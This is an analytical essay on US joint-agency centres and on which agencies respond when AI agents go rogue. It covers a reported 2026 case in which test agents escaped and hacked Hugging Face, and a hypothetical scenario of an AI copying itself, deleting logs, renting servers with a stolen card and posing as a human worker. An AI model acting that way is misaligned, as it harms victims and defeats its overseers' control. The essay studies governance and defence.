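Munsing and Lamb compared the task force with research on teams that combine different skills. They put most weight on a clear national mandate and on how the task force's leaders defined the job. At first the staff thought their task was to detect and track boats, which gave police agencies little reason to join. Later they followed shipments from tip to trial, so every partner had something to gain. The task force also let its partners take the credit and for years had no press officer. Customs and Border Protection eventually lent the task force as much as 80% of its planes.

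It also helps that agencies send people to Key West who are senior enough to commit their agency on the spot. "We never spoke to Washington," one leader recalled. Plans need broad agreement, and an agent whose informant might be exposed can veto an operation. But once a plan is approved, the debate stops, and fairly junior officers on the watch floor move ships and aircraft without asking anyone. A 600-page manual, negotiated line by line by the partners, gives them shared definitions of terms such as "tactical control".

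Joint centres have boundaries of their own, and smugglers exploited the one between the Key West task force and its counterpart in the Pacific by crossing back and forth, sometimes several times in one trip. During an operation with Guatemala, the crew of a Pacific task force ship refused to stand aside and seized the smugglers' boat themselves. The Guatemalans were so angry that they withdrew from joint operations. In 2003 the government moved the boundary far out into the Pacific, giving the Key West task force an area of 42 million square miles.

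Munsing and Lamb point out that the Pacific task force performed poorly even though it was just as far from Washington as this one, whose success some officials attribute to its distance. The Pacific task force had no tactical control over other agencies' ships and planes, went through four directors in one year, and had long-serving staff who "set up their own little kingdoms".

The arrangement in Key West is also fragile because agencies can withdraw what they lend, as the Pentagon did after September 2001. Sharing secrets so widely is risky too, and drug traffickers twice recruited Defense Department employees there.

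### The National Counterterrorism Center and Flight 253

Congress wrote the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) into law in 2004, after the 9/11 Commission found that nobody had been in charge of the hijackers' case. Its job was to bring together all the government's intelligence on terrorism, and its analysts could search the other agencies' databases.

On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to set off explosives hidden in his clothes on a flight from Amsterdam as it descended towards Detroit. The device failed to explode properly, and passengers overpowered him. His father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria about him, and embassy officials had recommended putting him on the No Fly List. CIA headquarters and the NCTC's watchlisting office decided the evidence was too thin for any watchlist.

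The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists fourteen points of failure. Some were old information gaps. The CIA sent out a key report only after the attack, and a misconfigured computer profile kept an FBI analyst from seeing reports in the FBI's own systems. But two senators on the committee, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, noted that neither the CIA nor the NCTC put the relevant reports together, though both had access to all of them.

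The committee found that no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking every terrorist threat, although Congress had created the NCTC for nearly that purpose. The NCTC's daily threat reports covered only the most serious cases, and no single office there examined the others. The NCTC regarded tracking threats as a team effort, and when the committee asked about this, it replied that "no one entity within the IC [intelligence community] has sole responsibility" for connecting the evidence.

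That answer has some merit, because an agency that knows another is responsible may stop looking. The State Department seems to have done so. It had its own power to cancel Abdulmutallab's visa but relied on the intelligence agencies' decision about the watchlist, and a consular officer's search missed the visa. Chambliss and Burr replied that overlapping work is a useful check only if one agency is ultimately answerable. The two arguments are compatible, because a system can have several agencies looking and still name the one that must follow up.

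The committee acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight, since the reports on Abdulmutallab were among thousands and other threats had looked more urgent. In 2010 the NCTC set up a group of analysts to pursue loose leads, in effect accepting part of the criticism.

### Two task forces and one Army major

After September 2001 the FBI set up many more Joint Terrorism Task Forces like the one that had helped detain Zacarias Moussaoui. In 2009 two task forces handled the same suspect, and each thought the other was responsible for him.

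Nidal Hasan was an Army psychiatrist in Washington. In December 2008 he wrote to Anwar al-Aulaqi, a radical cleric whom the San Diego task force was investigating, and asked whether a Muslim soldier who attacked fellow soldiers would count as a martyr. San Diego sent the lead to the Washington task force in January. The Webster Commission, an independent inquiry led by William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, described what happened next in its 2012 report.

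A supervisor in Washington took nearly fifty days to assign the lead. The investigator who received it, a Defense Department officer on the task force, first read it ninety days later and finished the work in four hours. He saw an Army file that praised Hasan's research on Islam, but he could not open the local files that recorded the Army's worries about Hasan. He and his supervisor decided not to interview Hasan, partly because doing so might harm his career.

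The San Diego office considered the check "a little slim". The agent there did not want to seem heavy-handed with another office, so he asked a Defense Department colleague to telephone the Washington investigator, whom the colleague had never met. The Washington office offered to look again if San Diego asked for something specific, but neither office took the matter further. San Diego staff had meanwhile reviewed sixteen further messages between Hasan and the cleric without connecting them to the lead. On 5 November 2009 Hasan shot and killed thirteen people at Fort Hood, Texas.

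By custom, the FBI office that received a lead owned it, but no written rule required this. The Webster Commission concluded that neither task force took effective ownership, and recommended formal policy on ownership and on settling disputes between offices. This was a duty gap within a single agency, between two joint centres the FBI had built to close gaps.

The military officers on the task forces did not close the information gap either. An officer in San Diego misread "Comm Officer" in Hasan's record as "communications officer" instead of "commissioned officer". His colleagues then feared that Hasan could see intelligence reports, so they did not send one to the Defense Department. According to the commission, the Washington investigator's position inside the department may have made him too deferential to the Army. Unlike the liaison officers in Key West, he lacked full access to his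 own department's files and could not speak for it.

The commission did not claim that better handling would have stopped Hasan, but the Washington supervisor said with hindsight that he would have opened an investigation if he had seen all the messages. An intelligence community panel looked at Hasan and Abdulmutallab together and found "several missed opportunities" that could have improved the odds of detecting them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Lessons from the 2009 Fort Hood Shooting*.

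### Fusion centers and the price of pooling powers

US state governments run the "fusion centers", which began in 2003 with federal grants and were meant to pass national intelligence to local police and spot signs of terrorism in what the police saw. In October 2012 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the results of a two-year inquiry. Its staff had read more than 600 unclassified reports covering about a year and found none that uncovered a terrorist threat. Homeland Security could not tell them what the centers had cost. Estimates ran from under $300 million to $1.4 billion, according to Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers*.

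Homeland Security called the findings outdated, inaccurate and too focused on written reports. The Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012) notes that department officials had credited the centers with helping to uncover a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The subcommittee's own parent committee denounced the findings and praised the centers, a judgement that Dansky (2012), a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, disputes. The department had a point about written reports, because two officers who have met can solve a case by phone without writing one, but this does not excuse the reports the centers did write.

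One report described a Muslim community group's list of recommended books. Others dealt with American citizens who spoke at mosques or talked to Muslim groups about parenting. The Church Committee had objected to this kind of personal and political detail in 1976. The centres' staff probably reported it because most states see very little terrorism and a new office needs to show some output.

Because joint centres combine agencies' powers, they risk letting each agency get around its own legal limits. Munsing and Lamb count it as a strength of the Key West task force that one agency can do what another has no authority to do. When the target is a speedboat in mid-ocean, the main effect is that someone can make the arrest. Inside the country, the same pooling can let police benefit from intelligence methods they are not allowed to use themselves, and let intelligence officers collect information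 about citizens through the police.

### Whether reorganising helps at all

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005) that the 2004 reforms were based on a mistake. He thought surprise attacks succeed mainly because there are too many possible targets and too many false warnings, and that reorganising agencies does not change this. In his view, a new layer at the top would slow the flow of information and push agencies towards a single opinion when the country needed several. The political scientist Richard Betts had written in 1978 that intelligence failures are more often political and psychological than organisational, and that fixing one weakness tends to bring back another.

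Flight 253 gives this view some support. The new NCTC had the reports, but its analysts were focused on Yemen rather than the United States, much as their predecessors had focused abroad in the summer of 2001. In the Fort Hood case, two officials wrongly judged Hasan's messages to be research. But both cases were also failures of organisation, because nobody at the NCTC had the job of following minor threats and the FBI had no rule on who owned a lead. Posner's argument is stronger against adding a new director or agency than against writing down who does what.

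### The conditions for a working repair

The staff in Key West had a narrow task and could see within days whether they had succeeded. They were responsible for each case until an agreed handover, and they could direct the ships and commit the agencies involved. The NCTC's task was vast, and it was unclear who was responsible for lesser threats. Both terrorism task forces included Defense Department staff, but their presence did not commit the department to anything.

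The evidence that these conditions caused the difference is only moderate. The best evidence is the task force's own history. Its organisation changed while the place and the drug stayed the same, and its results improved even as its resources shrank. But luck also played a part. In 1999 a man who had organised shipments for the trafficker Pablo Escobar became an informant, and the unit built around him provided a great many of the tips. The FBI agent who ran the unit trusted the task force because he had once lived next door to its director.

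Comparisons between centres are weaker still. Staff at Key West deal with smuggling every day and can learn from their mistakes, while an analyst looking for attack plots may work for years without finding a real one. The cases were also chosen by their outcomes. Researchers studied Key West because it was famous for succeeding, and commissions examined the others after something had gone wrong, which leaves out task forces that quietly stopped attacks.

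Munsing and Lamb accept that one case cannot prove a general rule. They report that US special operations teams in Iraq and Afghanistan copied the model within a couple of years and made dramatic gains, though this finding comes from another of their own studies. In 2010 the Department of Homeland Security also announced that it would model its operations on the task force, but it did not explain in the announcement what it understood the model to be.

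## Who responded when AI agents broke into other organisations in 2026

American agencies had decades to work out who should stop a drug boat, but in July 2026 they faced a kind of break-in that had hardly existed a year earlier. It involved AI agents, which are programs built around an AI model that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its agents could hack when they got out of the test environment and into another company's computers. This was an early case of rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside the control and against the intentions of those who built or run it.

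### Ten days in July

The victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents reached the open internet on 9 July and Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, according to Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) in *AI Gone Rogue*, a note by lawyers at Ballard Spahr. OpenAI reported that the main attack began on 8 July and peaked from 11 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

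On 16 July Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous system of AI agents that left more than 17,000 recorded events, and says the company had told law enforcement. Hugging Face staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, so the staff switched to a model that anyone can download and run.

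OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer that wanted to know whether its data was safe. On 19 July one of its monitoring tools raised an alert. On 20 July its staff found evidence that OpenAI's own agents were the intruders, and OpenAI (2026) said so publicly on 21 July.

Until five days after Hugging Face's announcement, the authorities had a victim and a complaint but no suspect, and OpenAI did not know that the suspects were on its own servers. After SolarWinds, naming the culprit took four months. The quicker identification in this case depended on OpenAI finding the evidence and choosing to admit what had happened. The FBI might have reached the same answer alone, but probably not in five days.

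Other companies then found cases of their own. Tucker (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that models from the AI company Anthropic had entered the systems of three organisations, a Meta model had hacked another company, and Google had made a similar disclosure. The companies described the intrusions as unintended results of testing. Anthropic had found its cases by rereading old test records after OpenAI's announcement, and two of its three victims had noticed nothing, according to Cohen and colleagues. By September Anthropic counted four incidents. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that many researchers at the leading AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer.

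### Who acted, and under which power

These are the main steps that American officials took in public.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Power they relied on | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | FBI | Federal criminal law | Received a report of the break-in but announced no investigation |
| 3 August | Attorneys general of 15 states | State consumer-protection and data-privacy law | Told OpenAI to keep its records and stop its hacking tests |
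| August | Alabama's attorney general | State consumer-protection law | Subpoenaed OpenAI |
| September | Senator Josh Hawley's subcommittee | Congressional oversight | Sent OpenAI 16 questions |
| 14 October | Federal Trade Commission | Federal law on unfair or deceptive business practices | Subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 14 October | At least eight states | State consumer-protection law | Sued OpenAI |
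| 16 October | CISA, the NSA and the Commerce Department | None needed for voluntary advice | Published guidance for AI companies |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | State law, including public nuisance | Sued OpenAI |
| 18 November | Arizona's attorney general | State criminal law | Announced a criminal investigation |

The FBI was among the first to know. Hugging Face told the agency, according to a letter that the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published on behalf of the 15 states. When The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, asked a week after the announcement whether OpenAI had disclosed the matter to federal authorities, the FBI declined to comment. The newspaper could not establish whether anyone had told the White House or the agencies responsible for cyber defence.

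By late September the FBI had still not announced an investigation. Its director, Kash Patel, told a congressional hearing that autonomous attacks were "the new frontier" and that the bureau needed to go after people who create such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Attorney General Todd Blanche promised to investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law. No federal charges appear to have followed by early December. The FBI often investigates without announcing it, so it may have been investigating anyway, but Patel's answer came close to declining the case.

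Meanwhile OpenAI did much of the work expected of a lead agency. It deactivated the unreleased prototype that had taken part in the attack, looked for other victims and notified the owners of accounts its agents had used, including one on each of four other services. It also hired the security company CrowdStrike and asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, for an outside assessment. OpenAI was better placed than any agency to do this because it had the logs, but it also had the most to gain from a mild report of the attack. METR and Redwood Research examined only the events of 7 to 13 July, although the activity that led to the breach had begun in May.

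Senator Hawley investigated the breach as chair of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, which would not usually handle a computer break-in. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* reports that he complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" in its published report, and asked for answers by 1 October. A subcommittee can make information public, but it cannot fine or prosecute anyone.

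### Why consumer-protection law came first

The first officials to make formal demands of OpenAI after the break-in relied on laws against misleading or mistreating customers rather than hacking laws.

Consumer-protection laws are easier to use because a case can rest on the difference between what a company told its customers and what it did, without proof that anyone at the company wanted a break-in. The states say OpenAI led people to believe that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing while the company cut corners. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, can also act against practices that are unfair but not deceptive. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

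State attorneys general also hold this power in their own right, so they did not have to wait for the FBI or a new act of Congress. They could act even if no computer in their state had been hacked, because people use ChatGPT in every state.

Their interest also fits Wilson's account of which new tasks agencies welcome, because these offices had long experience suing technology companies. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state over teenagers and social media. They also did not face a volunteer's dilemma. An attorney general who sues gets separate credit, and perhaps separate penalties for the state, so another state's lawsuit is little reason to hold back. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*), and California followed in early October. In November,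 Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware had also subpoenaed the company, only a year after approving its for-profit restructuring.

The FTC began its inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), but issued its subpoenas only in October. Curi (2026) writes in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

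Consumer law fits the break-ins badly, however, because Hugging Face was not harmed as the buyer of a faulty chatbot. Most of the complaints in the lawsuits of 14 October concern ChatGPT's advice to teenagers and vulnerable adults, and the rogue agents are one allegation among many (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). A court could rule for the states on the chatbot without deciding the allegation about the agents. OpenAI answered that it had built in protections for children, and that its review of misbehaving models had found nothing close to the July incident.

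The process is also slow. The 15 attorneys general told OpenAI on 3 August to "immediately cease and desist" from the kind of test that had gone wrong, but only a court could have ordered it to stop. An attorney general's office has no staff who could find an agent in a hospital network and remove it the same night.

California's lawsuit in November was aimed more directly at the break-ins. The state accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and creating a public nuisance, according to Associated Press' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old doctrine that states have used against polluters and others whose conduct endangers the community. California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses the company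 of answering subpoenas with public blog posts and redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). If that allegation is true, even subpoenas did not get the state all the information it sought.

Two days later Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that she would not name the other companies or the banks, so it is hard to judge how serious the matter is. Arizona had sued OpenAI under consumer law a month earlier.

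### Whether the hacking law reaches a developer

A federal hacking charge faces an obstacle because most offences under the CFAA require knowing or intentional conduct. If an OpenAI employee had hacked Hugging Face for the company's benefit, a court could have treated the employee's intent as the company's. But the agents did the hacking, and no human had told them to attack Hugging Face. No court has yet decided how to assess intent in such a case.

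Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports of the incident, they would read like an indictment containing "the defendant's own confession of guilt". But the substitution adds a person who meant to break in, which prosecutors lack. Whether the comparison is fair depends on whether the law should treat an agent more like an employee or more like a machine that malfunctioned.

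The Justice Department's guidance makes a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) difficult. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised, according to CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026). Leonard Bailey, who used to run the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, said he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the present law. Kiran Raj, another former Justice Department official, thought it "a pretty big stretch" to call the companies' conduct intentional.

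Lawyers on the other side have made three main arguments.

Cohen and colleagues point to a CFAA offence that applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. They argue that a company could be reckless if it turns off the safeguards of a very capable model, tells it to exploit software flaws and leaves it some connection to the outside. OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test to measure what the models could do. But the original problem remains, because recklessness in this offence applies only to the damage and the access must still be intentional.

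Their second argument rests on *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers. The program did more damage than Morris had intended, and he gave it no further instructions after releasing it, which resembles the agents' behaviour quite closely. However, Morris had written the program to get into other people's computers, while OpenAI's staff had set their agents to work on a test, so the case helps a prosecutor more with unplanned damage than with unplanned entry.

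Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI and cybersecurity, argues that ignorance works as a defence only once. After a second, third or fourth incident, Kajunju says, "we can't say that anymore". This argument seems to me the strongest of the three, and it gets stronger with time. It doesn't apply to the intrusions that Anthropic discovered in old records, because nobody there knew about them when they happened. It would apply to a company that ran the same kind of test in the same way in December 2026, but a judge would still have to accept that expecting a break-in is close enough to intending one.

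The answer could also depend heavily, as in the *Eagle S* case, on what people did once they knew something was wrong. Prosecutors might ask when OpenAI's staff first knew that the agents were loose. Hawley called it "reckless" that the company did not do more after researchers realised this. OpenAI maintains in its report that it learned of the breach at Hugging Face only a week afterwards, but concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. If internal messages show that somebody with the power to stop the test knew what was happening on 11 July, the accident defence looks much weaker.

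If such a law applies, prosecutors must still decide whether to use it. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared a developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not intending harm but knowing it could happen. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, said the Justice Department would have to consider whether to make an example of a company that tested recklessly and caused substantial damage.

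Hugging Face was not asking for a prosecution. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", although it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A prosecution might also discourage other companies from looking for break-ins. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had confessed, and without that search two of Anthropic's victims might never have learned that anyone had been in their systems. If the FBI had gone to OpenAI the next morning, Anthropic's lawyers might have advised against a search. The worry has limits, since OpenAI confessed only after Hugging Face had gone public. It is also an argument for treating companies that report themselves more leniently, while still charging those that hide break-ins.

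Civil courts may deal with these break-ins before criminal courts do. The CFAA lets victims sue for damages, and in September a private lawsuit sought a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, on the grounds that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI said the suit was without merit. If Bailey is right about the CFAA, federal criminal law has an authority gap when nobody told an agent to hack, and these civil cases fill only part of it.

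### The June order

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026, five weeks before the break-in. It covers powerful AI models and divides the work among several departments.

| Department or agency | Role under the order |
|---|---|
| Treasury | Sets up a clearinghouse, with the NSA and CISA, in which agencies and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and the repairs |
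| NSA | Its director decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models" |
| CISA | Issues directives to protect civilian federal systems and helps hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools |
| Commerce | Advises, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), on testing and on the arrangement with developers |
| Justice | Gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers |

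The Treasury, the NSA and CISA also had 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement with AI developers. Under it, a company can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. Under the order, none of this may be interpreted as a licensing requirement.

Review before release would have made little difference in July, because one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was already public and the other was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. Such a review also does not catch a model that gets out during a test. The part of the order on crime refers to anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer", which describes a person using AI to commit a crime. The order names no agency to deal with an AI that breaks in on its own.

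### Thirty people at the Commerce Department

Before the order, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit at Commerce that tests AI models, was the obvious candidate for the work. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements to examine models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. A few days later the announcement disappeared from its website. Sources told Gold, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN report, that the White House had asked for its removal because it would conflict with the coming order. The White House also told CAISI to step back and stop communicating with the public, and barred it from meetings with other agencies.

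Some officials wanted the NSA to do the testing. Others replied that only CAISI had the right staff, and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate work with companies. Much of the industry also preferred CAISI. But CAISI has roughly 30 staff and less than $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has about three times as many people and a much larger budget, so whichever agency does the testing will need more capacity. Both sides wanted the job, so this was a rivalry, unlike a case in which three duty officers each wait for another to respond.

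Administration officials told CNN that spreading responsibility is the right approach for a technology that touches so many industries, and a White House official said the president's team was working closely together.

Dividing responsibility among departments has some advantages. An agent that breaks into a bank concerns the Treasury, while one that breaks into a power station concerns CISA, and a single AI agency would need expertise in both. Departments also have different powers. Earlier in 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models temporarily because it feared that users could bypass the models' safeguards.

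But the reply is about who should have a say in policy. In Key West, several agencies contribute to the plan, and then one watch floor sends the ship. The officials' argument does not identify who would direct the response, and neither did the National Counterterrorism Center's after Flight 253. Directive 41 names leads for the investigation and for helping the victim. It gives less guidance on who should check at the developer that the agents have stopped and find out who else they attacked, which OpenAI did itself in July.

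### The task force and the October guidance

In early October, President Trump named four officials to lead a White House "Super Intelligence Force", including the intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, and the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson. The name follows an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). CAISI was also renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

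Within days the task force announced that AI companies must immediately report and fix incidents, in response to Anthropic's allegedly "fraudulent" use of government systems. The FBI and CISA had no such rule to rely on in July, when they had to hope that OpenAI would come forward. It is less clear what happens to a company that doesn't report. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so any penalty would have to come from an agency with its own powers, perhaps Ferguson's FTC, which would again make this a consumer protection matter.

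CISA, the NSA and the renamed CAISI published joint guidance on 16 October. They advise companies to strengthen the barriers around test environments, monitor those environments with outside tools, and check whether agents are leaving notes for one another. They also warn against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. METR's president had told Congress that this had become the industry's usual practice, because tests produce more data than people can read. The agencies also recommend written policies for shutting down a model or test, with senior executives involved in any decision to restart.

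*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the guidance contains ten practices, including some for responding to and reporting an incident. All are voluntary. Still, three agencies agreed on the text a few months after the White House had kept one of them out of meetings.

Two weeks later CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts thought the group could struggle to deal with critical infrastructure companies without CISA. The agency may have taken part out of public view, since its name was on the October guidance. But a water company that finds an AI agent in its control system already knows CISA, and may never have heard of the Super Intelligence Force. Even if Clayton takes over the White House cyber office as planned, none of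 his three jobs will put him in command of the FBI's investigators or CISA's technicians.

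## Which agencies would own a rogue AI at each stage of its spread

OpenAI could switch off the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they ran on its own computers. An AI that had copied itself onto other people's machines would be harder to stop, and it is much less clear whose job it would be to stop it. The case below is hypothetical. No court has ruled on facts like these, so the legal readings are inferences from the wording of the laws, except where a named author makes the argument.

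### An invented case in four stages

A trained AI model is essentially a large file of numbers, known as its weights. Anyone with the file and powerful enough computers can run the model. Suppose that an American company has an agent maintaining the software in its data centre, and that the agent begins to do things nobody asked for:

1. It starts extra copies of itself on idle machines and deletes the log entries that would show them.
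2. One copy rents servers from a hosting company in Ohio, pays with a stolen card number and sends the weights there.
3. The Ohio copy spreads to servers in the Netherlands, Brazil and Russia, some rented and some hacked. By now the developer has shut down every copy it can reach.
4. The remaining copies earn money by writing software for small businesses, which think they have hired a person. They pay two people to rent more machines.

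A rogue AI could spread quickly. Sending a model with one terabyte of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. In January 2000, a flight of about that length was enough for two future hijackers to reach Bangkok before the CIA's message did.

Under American law as it stood in December 2026, responsibility would fall roughly as follows.

| Where the AI is | Who may look | Who may act | Who must act | Who would hear of it |
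|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's machines | The developer; officials with its consent or a legal order | The developer | Nobody, under federal statute | California's emergency office, in some cases |
| Rented servers in Ohio | The hosting company; the FBI with a warrant | The hosting company; the FBI with a warrant | Nobody | The FBI, if somebody complains about the card |
| Servers in several countries | Each country's police; the NSA, if this counts as foreign intelligence | Each country's police; Cyber Command, on the president's orders | Nobody | Whichever police force a victim calls |
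| Earning money, with helpers | Banks; the Treasury's financial crime unit | Banks, by closing accounts; police, if there is a crime | Nobody, though banks must report suspicious payments | The Treasury |

### On the developer's machines

While a rogue AI is still running on its developer's computers, the developer can inspect or shut down any of it, because it owns the machines, the logs and the model. Officials can inspect them only if the company agrees or a legal order compels it. They would struggle to justify a search warrant, because a company's own program running on its own computers is not obviously illegal.

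No federal statute requires the company to shut the copies down or tell anyone about them, and the White House task force cannot enforce its October reporting rule by itself. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does require companies to report "critical safety incidents". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, note that these include loss of control. Companies have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger.

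The California definition, though, counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures somebody, so hidden copies on idle machines would not qualify. They might count under another heading, which covers models that deceive their developer to get round monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company would be the first to judge that risk.

An employee who disagreed with that judgement might not know whom to call. Two years before the July break-ins, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) described a similar scenario, in which worried staff at an AI company could warn the government but did not know which official to contact. It added that a junior official who received such a warning might not know where to send it.

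Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a framework for responding to such emergencies, that developers are the earliest line of defence. He thinks that without much stronger regulation, they are probably the only parties able to stop a hostile AI while closing a single data centre is still enough. He seems right about who is able to act, but this leaves the decision with a company that may be embarrassed by the problem and reluctant to stop profitable work.

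### On rented servers in the same country

In some ways the police have an easier time once the AI reaches Ohio, because there is now a crime. The stolen card number gives agents grounds for a search warrant, which lets them search a place for evidence without naming a suspect. The hosting company can act even faster by closing the account under its terms of service.

A hosting company has no duty to investigate its customers. American internet companies must report child sexual abuse material when they learn of it, and Congress could write a similar duty for programs that seem to be renting computers for themselves. No such duty exists now. If a program paid with a stolen card, the hosting company would see a customer who pays on time, at least until the cardholder complained.

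Monitoring the copies' traffic in real time is harder than searching a server. The owner of a hacked computer can invite the police to monitor an intruder without a court order, but not to monitor a customer who has a contract with the owner. For that, agents would need a wiretap order. To issue an ordinary criminal wiretap order, a judge must find probable cause that "an individual" is committing one of a list of crimes, and a program is not an individual.

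The other route is FISA, which requires probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The Act's list of foreign powers covers:

- foreign governments and factions, and organisations that foreign governments control;
- foreign political organisations;
- groups engaged in international terrorism;
- foreign groups that spread weapons of mass destruction.

A program written in California that works for no government fits none of these categories. Terrorism comes closest, but FISA's definition requires violence or danger to human life, along with an apparent aim of intimidating a population or influencing a government. Copies of the program might meet that definition if they threatened to cut a hospital's power unless officials left them alone, but they would not meet it by quietly renting servers.

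The AI does not fit easily as an agent of a foreign power either. FISA defines a "person" to include any "entity", so a judge might conceivably accept an AI as a person, but the AI would still have to be working for a foreign power. If a foreign government had stolen the weights and was running the copies itself, FISA would easily apply.

Congress addressed a similar gap in 2004. With the Moussaoui case in mind, it amended FISA so that agents could use it against a foreign terrorist acting alone. The provision, often called the "Moussaoui fix", lapsed in 2020. A comparable amendment for rogue AI would be short, but civil liberties groups would want to know how agents could tell an AI's account from a person's before reading the messages.

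Prosecutors also have no obvious suspect to charge. The CFAA punishes "whoever" commits the offence, and in federal statutes that word covers people and companies but not software. Prosecutors could charge the developer or one of its staff, but they would have the same trouble proving intent as they do over Hugging Face.

These obstacles matter mainly once investigators know what they are dealing with. In the first days they would probably suspect a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service, and either suspicion could support a wiretap. But if the FISA court approved surveillance of what looked like a Russian operation, and a week of that surveillance showed that no Russian was involved, the agents would lose their legal basis for it.

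### Copies in several countries

Once copies of the AI are running in the Netherlands, Brazil and Russia, the developer cannot switch them off and the FBI cannot lawfully seize the servers by itself, so each country's police have to act on their own soil. More than seventy countries belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which requires each to keep a 24-hour contact point to help the others preserve evidence. The Netherlands and Brazil are members, but Russia is not.

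The arrangement resembles the standing agreements that let the Coast Guard board foreign boats, and it might work quite well for copies in member countries. But its members agreed to punish hacking "when committed intentionally", and a Dutch prosecutor may have as much trouble as an American one finding a person who intended the hacking.

American intelligence agencies may not have a clear mandate to look for a rogue AI abroad. The National Security Act defines foreign intelligence as information about foreign governments, organisations and persons, or about international terrorism. An American-made program on a Brazilian server is arguably none of these. The NSA could still look for it while a foreign government might be behind it, and if that were ruled out, the agency's lawyers might find a broader reading of the definition.

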